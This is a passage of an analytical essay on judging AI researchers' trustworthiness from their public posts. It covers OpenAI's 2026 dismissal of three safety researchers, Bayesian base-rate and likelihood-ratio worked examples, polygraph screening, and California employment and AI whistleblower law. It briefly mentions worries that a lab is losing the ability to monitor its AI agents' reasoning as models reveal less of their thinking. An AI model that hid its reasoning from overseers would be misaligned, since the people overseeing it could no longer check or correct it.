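Korbak, by contrast, dealt with Greenblatt because OpenAI had put Korbak on the team working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs. Korbak said the two communicated through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal.

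On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several people, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

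According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information, and told the Journal that he takes confidentiality very seriously and never shares such information with reporters. OpenAI has published no evidence that he was the source, or that any of the three gave him a secret. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

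#### What each researcher answered

The three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and in posts and interviews. The table combines their accounts with what an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal.

| Researcher | Reason they say they heard | Their answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules for the investigation | It had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals |
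| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove her access, and reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

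Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, without telling him what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had implied he leaked its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied leaking it and said the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext.

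Wang's case is the most puzzling because she says OpenAI dismissed her over access that OpenAI says it didn't mind. The company may have objected to how she used the access, but she says she shared nothing from the email, and OpenAI has not publicly accused her of anything more specific.

In their letter, the three also denied being the source for The Information's article. They argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to limit such designs. This is plausible, since a rival that learns a technique works has more reason to copy it. But an employee who wanted to stop the industry from adopting hard-to-read models might expect a news story to alarm people, and Pachocki responded to the story by warning publicly about a race towards such models. The researchers' convictions are therefore poor evidence either way about who leaked the design.

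#### A breach of trust "beyond" the letter

On October 9 OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't describe it because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They said OpenAI had not dismissed the three for raising safety concerns, never dismisses anyone for that, and is very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.

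The letter doesn't mention Signal or disappearing messages, which the Journal described two weeks later. The chats could be part of what OpenAI meant, although the company's phrase suggests something more serious than using the wrong app. The letter mentions a rumour about a board-level memo that somebody had shared. The three said that OpenAI had never raised it with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption.

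OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and they say they never shared its confidential information with anyone outside the company. Both claims may be true, because an employee who discusses permitted material over an app the company hasn't approved has broken a rule without revealing a secret. That would be careless or disobedient, and a lab might reasonably dismiss someone for it, but it isn't a confidentiality breach unless protected information got out.

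The disappearing messages don't settle whether the researchers leaked. Korbak called them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If, for example, 80 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of honest employees delete their messages automatically, finding the setting on someone's phone should raise suspicion only slightly. The setting also destroyed the evidence that would have answered the question, which would have been the researchers' best defence if they were innocent. OpenAI lost the record it would need to check what its employees had told an outsider during a sensitive investigation, so it had a good reason to insist on approved channels.

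Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI's leaders say they agree with the letter's recommendations, including the one on monitoring. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company would say so whether or not it meant it. He added that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's history. He also said the accusation was vague enough to cover anything from a pretext to conduct no employer could accept.

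Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on October 29, calling the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked for answers by November 13 on what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. The word "whistleblowers" doesn't quite fit the researchers' own account, because they say they talked to outsiders as part of their work and revealed nothing confidential.

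The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. METR was still one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on November 16, though with narrower access than Altman had promised.

### Outspoken people who simply left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written about AI on LessWrong for years, resigned from his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI in April 2024, the same month Aschenbrenner was dismissed. According to Transformer, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. He said he had given up equity so that he could criticise it freely. In an interview with Fortune (2024), he complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AI's risks, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what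 they could publish. Neither article reports that anyone accused him of revealing a secret.

Kokotajlo's convictions were probably as strong as Aschenbrenner's, and he was at least as willing to annoy the company. He expressed them by giving up money and talking about the company's culture. An employer might dislike such criticism, but a person can call a company reckless for years without revealing how it trains its models.

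The Journal reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed him. As he left, he warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning spread widely, but no report has accused him of a breach.

Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI as of May 2024, including Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two of the eight for alleged leaks. One of the others, Jan Leike, had co-led the Superalignment team and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By July 2026 he was working at Anthropic, so his criticism of OpenAI evidently hadn't stopped another lab from employing him.

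Disputes over safety can also end in dismissals unrelated to leaks. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive after she opposed its plans for AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". In the same week, a researcher resigned over the company's advertising plans and explained why in a newspaper essay. Neither appears to have been accused of leaking.

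### Money and other private motives

Ding's case is the clearest breach in the table. Prosecutors charged him in 2024 with copying confidential files about the hardware and software that Google uses to train AI, and with secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that Google let thousands of employees see the files and so had not treated them as secrets.

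The accusation against Li is similar but much less certain. In August 2025 xAI sued him, claiming he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI may be right, but it also has a commercial interest in keeping a departing engineer away from a competitor.

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events such as the date of a product launch. As METR warns its staff, such a bet can itself reveal a secret, because other traders notice when somebody confidently backs an unlikely date. OpenAI did not name the employee, so outsiders cannot check what that person had written about AI safety.

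A lab that used alarm about AI as its warning sign would have had no reason to suspect Ding, the only person in the table whom a court has convicted. His case fits Herbig's finding that money was the most common main motive among American spies, but one conviction can't establish that greed is a bigger danger than principle at AI labs.

### Three people out of 394

OpenAI dismissed three outspoken researchers at once, but whether three is a large number depends on how many outspoken researchers the company had. Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from July 2026. If all three signed it and all three committed a breach, 0.76 per cent of the signers committed one.

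The signatures are easy to confirm. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the public list saved on July 28, when 1,134 people had signed, 330 of them from OpenAI. The list includes Korbak, Balesni and Wang as OpenAI employees and Coxon as an Anthropic employee. The figure of 394 OpenAI signatures comes only from the researchers' letter, but it is plausible. It is 19 per cent higher than the July 28 count, and the total rose by a similar 22 per cent, to the 1,386 that Wang gave in a later post.

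The breaches are unconfirmed, so the share of signers publicly shown to have committed one is zero. The 0.76 per cent also covers only about nine weeks, from the date of the copied list to the dismissals. At the same pace it would be a little over 4 per cent a year, but all three dismissals came from a single investigation, so it would be rash to assume that the pace will continue.

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was also a mild act. The text asks the US government to back international work on technical and political means of slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary. It doesn't ask anybody to stop work or reveal anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape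 the wording. A signature therefore shows that someone publicly held an opinion their employer found acceptable.

Choosing a narrower group can change the figure more than thirtyfold. If 20 people at OpenAI had posted warnings as blunt as Balesni's, three dismissals would be 15 per cent of them. Transformer lists eight departures, and the two dismissals for alleged leaks are 25 per cent of those, but the list leaves out every worried employee who stayed. None of these percentages is a breach rate for people with strong convictions.

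### What about everyone who didn't sign?

Even a confirmed figure for signers would mean little without one for other employees. Suppose 6,000 people at OpenAI didn't sign. If 46 of them had committed a breach in the same nine weeks, their rate would be about the same as the signers' supposed 0.76 per cent. If 5 had, it would be much lower, and if 200 had, much higher. Nobody outside the company knows the number, and OpenAI may not know it either.

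OpenAI does not usually announce dismissals, and a salesperson fired for forwarding a customer list is unlikely to make the news. The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang became a national story because the three had helped with a famous investigation and spoke up afterwards. The number of untraced breaches is also unknown. Somebody apparently told The Information about Astra's design, and nobody has publicly established who. That person might have signed the petition or might have had no interest in AI safety.

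The company's search could also have distorted the count. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Greenblatt and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. Starting with a suspect's acquaintances is sensible, but a safety researcher's acquaintances inside a lab are mostly other safety researchers. A search for chats with Greenblatt would not have found an engineer who had described the same design to an investor.

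Suppose a lab has 400 outspoken employees and 400 quiet ones, with four leakers in each group. Investigators check half the phones in the outspoken group and one in twenty in the quiet group, and checking a leaker's phone always exposes them. On average, the investigators will catch two outspoken leakers. About four times out of five, they will catch no quiet ones, and they may conclude that outspoken employees are more likely to leak.

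It isn't certain that this happened at OpenAI. The Journal reported that the company also questioned other people, but the newspaper did not identify them or say how outspoken they had been. Bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a company that dismisses a well-known critic can expect angry articles and letters from Congress. It might therefore overlook a small offence by Korbak for which it would dismiss an unknown engineer. OpenAI's leaders say they had supported the three and "placed enormous trust in them", which would be consistent with some initial reluctance.

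### People whose job was to talk to outsiders

Korbak had to talk to METR because OpenAI had assigned him to help it. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits, which he could hardly do without talking to people at other organisations. Most lab engineers have no such duties, so they have far fewer chances to say too much.

Suppose every work conversation with an outsider carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a breach, whoever is speaking. Someone who has 300 such conversations a year has a 26 per cent chance of at least one breach, while someone who has five has a 0.5 per cent chance. Judging them by breaches alone would make the first person look about fifty times worse, even though the two may be equally discreet.

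The rules for these conversations also seem to have been unclear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that conduct it considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had made almost the same complaint about his document. All four had an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI describes the policies that the three broke as clear, but has not said publicly which ones they were.

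A fair test would compare outspoken safety researchers with quieter colleagues who talk to outsiders just as often, such as people in sales, recruitment or partnerships. OpenAI could do this from its own files if it recorded breaches in those departments as carefully as it searched for the source of the Astra story.

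## How far should a public record shift a decision about access?

The known cases at AI labs are too few and too disputed to give a breach rate for outspoken researchers or anyone else. A lab that wants to use our researcher's posts therefore has to assume a breach rate for people like her, then work out how much the posts should change it, which is usually less than people expect.

The calculation needs two numbers. The base rate is the share of a group who would commit a breach, and it is the lab's starting estimate for a member it knows nothing else about. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a sign appears among people who go on to commit a breach as among those who don't.

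### A warning sign among 1,000 candidates

All figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 1,000 researchers want access and 10 of them would commit a breach. The lab searches their posts for a warning sign, such as contempt for non-disclosure agreements. It finds the sign in 60 per cent of those who would commit a breach and 30 per cent of the rest.

| | Would commit a breach | Would not | Total |
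|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 6 | 297 | 303 |
| No sign | 4 | 693 | 697 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 303 people with the sign, 6 would commit a breach. That is about 2 per cent, double the overall rate of 1 per cent, but a lab that turned away all 303 would lose 297 people who would have kept its secrets.

Odds give the same answer without a table:

**odds before × likelihood ratio = odds after**

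The odds of a breach start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 30, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 99. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 2 ÷ 101, or about 2 per cent.

A reassuring record works the same way. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers who would commit a breach treat other people's unpublished results carefully in their posts, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. If the lab finds such care in her posts, the odds that she would commit a breach halve from 1:99 to 0.5:99, and the lab's confidence in her rises from 99 per cent to about 99.5 per cent.

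Assuming a ratio of 2 doesn't underrate the evidence. If a lab's scores correlated at 0.3 with discretion, which is better than recruiters achieved using Facebook pages, a score in the lower half would have a ratio of only about 1.6.

### What would it take for the record to decide the matter?

The same sign means different things at different base rates:

| Base rate | Risk after a ratio of ½ | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 100 |
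|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 9% |

If one candidate in 1,000 would commit a breach, a warning sign that doubles the odds raises the risk to about one in 500. Even with a sign 50 times as strong, a candidate would be about ten times more likely to keep the lab's secrets than to reveal them.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, worked out how high a sign's likelihood ratio must be for the sign to be right about at least half the people it flags. The ratio is how many times more common the sign is among people who will do the predicted thing than among people who won't. If 1 per cent of people will do it, the ratio must be at least 99. Pollanen estimated ratios of about 2 to 6 for the tools American courts use to predict which defendants will be rearrested for violence before trial. Those tools draw on criminal records,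 and researchers can check them against later arrests. A lab reading forum posts has no comparable data on leaks, so it has little reason to expect a higher ratio.

Some signs are very strong. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the example of DNA evidence, where the likelihood ratio can be around a trillion, enough to identify one suspect among a million people. A public record could occasionally contain a decisive sign too, such as a post publishing a previous employer's secrets and boasting about it. If one in ten people who would commit a breach had written such a post, and one in a thousand of the rest, the ratio would be 100. The lab would have good reason to worry about anyone who had written one, but checking for such posts would miss nine in ten of the people who would commit a breach.

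A lab also has to know how common a sign is among harmless people, as with the disappearing messages at OpenAI. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models could find insider threats in the records of an invented company. Two models earned the same score for the accuracy of their verdicts, but one wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of the ordinary cases and the other 81.3 per cent. The first reported three people and the second reported 41.

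People who write a lot are especially likely to set off false alarms. Suppose one harmless post in 500 contains a sentence that would alarm a nervous manager. The manager would find at least one such sentence from 4 per cent of harmless people who have written 20 posts, but from 63 per cent of those who have written 500. Pollanen found a similar problem with defendants from heavily policed groups, who collect more marks against them even if they are no more dangerous. A fair comparison for our researcher is therefore a trustworthy person who has written as much.

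### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known official statement of the problem is about the polygraph, or lie detector, which the US government used to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumes a more accurate test than the evidence supported.

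| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict, to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the sensitive setting, only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. On the strict setting, a spy is about 51 times as likely to fail as a loyal person. That likelihood ratio is far higher than a lab could expect from someone's posts, but 39 of the 41 people who fail are loyal.

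Passing the strict test lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.1 to 0.08 per cent. The National Research Council worried that officials in several agencies seemed to believe a pass cleared an employee of suspicion. A lab that finds nothing alarming in a researcher's posts could make the same mistake.

People who fail the test are much more likely to be guilty when the base rate is high. In a second imaginary group, of 10,000 criminal suspects, half were guilty, and so were between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed, depending on the setting. A weak sign can likewise be more useful to a lab after a leak than before one. If exactly one of four people leaked a document, each starts with a 25 per cent chance of being the leaker. A sign with a ratio of 2 raises one person's chance to 40 per cent. That is a reason to look at that person first, but there is still a 60 per cent chance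 that the leaker is one of the other three.

The Council concluded that if agencies screened staff with polygraphs at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but it doesn't make any particular alarm more likely to be true, as the Council had pointed out about a similar proposal for the FBI.

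### Three compliments from the same circle

Suppose the researcher has high karma, many citations and a friend who praises her to the lab. A manager decides that each of these halves the risk, multiplies the three ratios to get one eighth, and concludes that the risk has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.13 per cent. (Even one half is generous for karma.)

The manager may multiply the ratios only if the three compliments are independent. But the people who upvote her posts may also cite her papers, and the friend may admire her because everyone else does. In the extreme case, anyone who has one of the three has all of them, so the second and third add nothing and the risk stays at 0.5 per cent, four times the manager's figure. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates this double-counting with Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys a second copy of a newspaper to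 check a story he read in the first.

The two signs usually overlap only partly, so the lab should work out the second sign's ratio among people who already have the first. Suppose that among researchers with high karma, 80 per cent of those who would commit a breach also have many citations, compared with 90 per cent of those who would not. The citations have a ratio of 0.89 rather than one half, and together with the karma they lower the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.45 per cent.

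Some evidence suggests that AI safety researchers form a fairly closed circle. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 73.5 per cent of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety specialists. This is only indirect evidence for a lab, because it measures co-authorship and not who upvotes or recommends whom.

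People are bad at noticing this sort of overlap. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes experiments in which many participants double-counted reports that shared a source. On a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it), the median participant scored 0.68. Higher stakes barely changed the median (0.65), but it fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task, according to figures published with the study. A lab might therefore do better if it wrote down where each compliment came from before judging their combined weight.

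Warning signs can overlap too. Suppose the lab looks for three independent signs, each as common as the one in the first example. If it flags anyone with at least one sign, it will catch 94 per cent of the people who would commit a breach, but also flag 66 per cent of everyone else, so the ratio falls to 1.4. If it flags only people with all three, the ratio rises to 8 and their risk to about 7 per cent, but it will miss most of those who would commit a breach. As the National Research Council noted about combining security checks, any dependence between tests reduces the new information each one adds. If the three signs are one complaint about secrecy repeated in three posts, the ratio is still 2.

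### One record, several risks

Each kind of breach needs its own base rate and likelihood ratio, though the example so far has treated all breaches alike. The Council thought that telling secrets to someone unauthorised, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common than spying. The likelihood ratios can also differ, because the same posts can make one kind of breach more likely and another less likely.

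Suppose again that our researcher fears AI and has written that she would go public if a lab hid a serious danger. The figures in the table are invented and leave out protected disclosures. We assume that nobody commits more than one kind of breach.

| Kind of breach | Risk before reading her posts | Likelihood ratio | Risk after | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | 0.6% | 1 | 0.6% | $1 million |
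| Disclosure on principle | 0.3% | 3 | 0.9% | $1 million |
| Theft for gain | 0.1% | ½ | 0.05% | $50 million |

Given the posts, the lab's expected loss falls from $59,000 to about $40,000, because she is now less likely to commit the most expensive breach. Her total risk rises from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, so a manager who looked only at that figure would count the posts against her. If the lab's most damaging secret were instead a failed safety test, the same posts would increase its expected loss.

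A single trustworthiness score would hide all this. A lab can instead list what the researcher would see and ask who might want to reveal each item and why.

### Where should the lab draw the line?

Once the lab has estimated the risk, it has to decide how much risk is too much. Doctors face a similar choice when they must treat a patient, or not, without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the standard formula for the probability of disease above which treatment is worthwhile:

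**threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)**

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a lab, "treatment" means refusing access. B is the harm it avoids by refusing someone who would have committed a breach, minus the value of the work she would have done. H is the value it loses by refusing someone who would have kept its secrets.

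Suppose refusing a good researcher costs the lab $200,000, and admitting one who reveals a training method costs it $19.8 million. The second cost is 99 times the first, so the lab should refuse an applicant if the risk that she would reveal a method is above 1 per cent. If her posts contain the warning sign and her risk is 2 per cent, admitting her costs the lab about $396,000 on average and refusing her costs about $196,000, so it should refuse her. If her record is reassuring and her risk is 0.5 per cent, admitting her costs about $99,000 and refusing her about $199,000, so it should admit her.

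In this case her record settles the matter, but only because the threshold happens to lie between 0.5 and 2 per cent. With other secrets the lab would make the same decision whatever she had written:

| What she would see | Saved by refusing someone who would commit a breach | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results due for publication soon | $1.8 million | 10% | Admit her with either record |
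| A training method | $19.8 million | 1% | Depends on her record |
| The lab's most valuable secrets | $199.8 million | 0.1% | Refuse her with either record |

Losing a good researcher may also cost the lab more than $200,000. The National Research Council thought that wrongly rejecting an applicant usually costs the government little, unless the job needs very specialised skills. If our researcher is one of the few people who can do the work and losing her would cost $1 million, the threshold for the training method rises to almost 5 per cent, and the lab should admit her despite the warning sign.

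The base rate is the least well-supported number here. If it is 0.1 per cent, the warning sign raises her risk to only 0.2 per cent, and the lab in the original example should let her see the training method. A manager who assumes 1 per cent and one who assumes 0.1 per cent will therefore make opposite decisions about access from the same posts, and neither has data to prove the other wrong.

The Council advised against using calculations like this to decide on polygraph screening, because the estimates were too weak and there was no agreed way to weigh things like staff morale against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That is a good reason not to trust the exact threshold, but the calculation still shows what a manager would have to believe to refuse her access. For instance, a manager who would refuse her access to results due for publication soon must think that her risk is above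 10 per cent or that those results are far more valuable than the table assumes.

The lab can also raise the threshold by limiting what it shows her. If she can do her work without learning the training method, and could at most reveal results that are due for publication soon, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The lab could then admit her despite the warning sign.

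## What are the costs and legal limits of judging people by their public writing?

When a lab refuses a good researcher because of her posts, it loses her work, valued at $200,000 in the earlier example. Such refusals also harm other people. Some kinds of honest researcher are easier to misjudge than others, and everyone who hears about the refusal may become more careful about what they write. In some places the refusal may also be illegal.

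### People with little to read

Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers want access, and 1 per cent would commit a breach, whether or not they write in public. Only 200 have written enough for the lab to judge. If it admits only those 200, it turns away 792 people who would have kept its secrets, and the risk from each person it admits is still 1 per cent. The lab's staff may feel safer because they know more about the people they let in.

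Some of the other 800 have published little because they are discreet or because they had no choice. An engineer who spent ten years at a company that reviews everything its staff publish might have two papers and no posts. She may be unable even to name the projects she kept secret, as OpenAI's early GPT-4 testers were.

Others work in a different language or belong to different social circles. In an unofficial 2024 survey of LessWrong users, 274 people gave their country. About two thirds of them named the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, three named India, and fewer than three named China. About 81 per cent of the survey's respondents were cisgender men. A survey of the effective altruism community that year had 2,078 respondents, of whom 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white. Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's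 top 25.

These figures suggest that a lab that relies on the forums will overlook many able people, but they can't show how many. The respondents were volunteers, and the number answering the LessWrong survey fell from 558 to 279 in a year. The effective altruism survey's organisers pointed out that nobody knows the community's true make-up. Neither set of figures shows how much karma different groups receive, or whether any lab has refused someone for lack of a forum record.

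Newcomers can also do badly for reasons unrelated to their character. One new LessWrong user wrote a deliberately sensational post about a celebrity divorce and expected readers to notice the sarcasm. The post fell to a score of −22 and got three comments, so its author couldn't tell what the voters objected to, and a lab that found it five years later would know even less. LessWrong's rules on model-written text are also strictest for first-time posters, which is a problem for a researcher who drafts in Korean and has a language model turn the draft into English.

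Researchers who write under a pseudonym may have good reasons to keep it, but when they apply for a position they must either reveal it or appear to have no public record. On the EA Forum, an account called Omega published critiques of prominent AI safety labs. Another user objected that anonymous accusations are easy to abuse, and proposed that a small panel of trusted people check such authors' credentials and interests. That user was also anonymous, posting from a throwaway account, and one reader concluded that people feared the consequences of criticism more than the reader had expected.

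A Californian lab can't ask applicants to list their online pseudonyms. Section 980 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to require or ask applicants to disclose their personal social media. The law makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct by employees, but that exception doesn't cover hiring.

### What people stop writing

In a LessWrong discussion about reputation, several users described posts they had never published. One had abandoned at least four ideas because of the stress of community scrutiny. Another feared making unpopular political statements more than making mistakes, which they could always correct. A third, who had talked to many of the site's authors, thought that concern for reputation strongly affected what people wrote. In this user's experience, authors worried less about other LessWrong users than about outsiders, including organisations that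 might one day search everything an author had written for red flags.

The pressure can also be useful. The user who had abandoned those ideas for posts held views further left than the site's average, and said that having to defend those views in comments prompted them to check their reasons and do some research. People who have trouble posting are more likely to join a discussion about it, so the thread can't show how common the trouble is.

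The evidence about government surveillance is better. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet, then asked how willing they would be to discuss American air strikes on Facebook. Those who thought surveillance was justified were especially likely to keep quiet when they believed most people disagreed with them.

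Neither study was about researchers or jobs. Reading an encyclopaedia article is also different from publishing an opinion, and a government can do worse things to people than refuse them access to a lab. On the other hand, a researcher can be fairly sure that a lab will read her posts before admitting her, while a Wikipedia reader has little reason to think anyone is watching.

If researchers do become more careful, the lab's evidence changes. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people who would commit a breach had written contemptuously about non-disclosure agreements, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Suppose everyone learns that labs look for such remarks. People planning a breach have the most reason to delete them, so their figure drops to 10 per cent. The figure for the rest drops only to 20 per cent, because some of them are too stubborn or too honest to delete theirs. The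 likelihood ratio falls from 2 to ½, and a lab that still treats the remarks as a warning sign is now mostly turning away people who are candid about their opinions.

The effect on people who already work at labs is harder to measure. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that its statements about them might have left colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, but nobody appears to have published a survey of how many kept quiet. Some people leave instead of staying quiet. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reported Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained at OpenAI. He described those who left as "individually giving up". He blamed the company's attitude to risk,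 not its reading of anyone's posts, but if frank employees leave first, the writing of those who stay will be a misleading guide to what the whole staff used to think.

### Political activity in California

Several leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are headquartered in California, which protects employees' politics more strongly than many American states do. *Labor Code section 1101* (Public.Law) bars employers from having a policy that controls, or tends to control, employees' political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to make employees take up or give up a political activity.

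California's courts have come to read the word "political" broadly. In *Lockheed Aircraft Corp. v. Superior Court* (Gibson, 1946), a suit by eighteen former employees of an aircraft manufacturer, the court connected legal protection for political activity with the orderly conduct of government. The state's Supreme Court went further in a 1979 case about a telephone company accused of discriminating against gay people. According to *Employers, Employees, Professors, Students*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the court counted any "espousal of a candidate or a cause" as political if the person also acts to persuade others.

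Signing *Pacing the Frontier* would very probably qualify, since the petition asks the US government to act. So would a series of posts urging a slowdown in AI development. A post explaining why a training method fails would not qualify. No court appears to have ruled on any of these activities, so a lab and its lawyers have to reason by analogy.

The state's Attorney General and his chief assistant, Van de Kamp and Kempsky (1986), argued in *Opinion No. 85-404* that the protection also covers people who have not declared their views. They reasoned that the legislature could not have meant to protect an open Democrat while letting an employer dismiss a suspected secret one. They also thought that any reduction in an employee's status or benefits would count as a loss. By that reasoning, a lab could be breaking the law if it took an employee off a sensitive project because her posts suggested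 that she privately favoured a pause. Courts give such opinions weight but don't have to follow them.

Both sections refer to "employees", and lawyers differ slightly on whether they also cover job applicants. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a footnote in the 1979 decision as covering "applicants for employment as well as on the job employees". Plaintiff Magazine's *Let's talk politics* reads the same footnote as meaning only that the sections might apply to applicants, but adds that an appeal court in 1991 described the point as settled. An employer that breaks these rules commits a crime punishable by a $1,000 fine or a year in jail, and the employee can sue for damages.

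A lab could argue that one manager's decision about one person isn't a "policy", but that would be hard to defend if the lab's written guide for screening applicants listed support for an AI pause as a warning sign.

### Reporting a danger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some people who report dangers from AI. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) bars these developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on transparency. A catastrophic risk is a risk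 that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The people she may tell are the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, and another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside safety organisations are not included.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If leaving the failed safety test out of the lab's public report misled readers about such a risk, a covered employee who took the test results to the Attorney General would be making a protected disclosure. SB 53 would not protect her if she sent the same results to a newspaper. An old post in which she promised to report dangers to the authorities therefore describes something a lab may not punish her for doing.

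Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also offer an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it. This helps the researcher who raises a concern and hears nothing for three months, at least if she is a covered employee.

Many employees are not covered. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who makes training faster may fall outside it, even if she is the first to notice a danger. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, still protects employees who report suspected violations of law, but it is less useful to her if what she has found is dangerous and legal.

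### Background reports and beliefs

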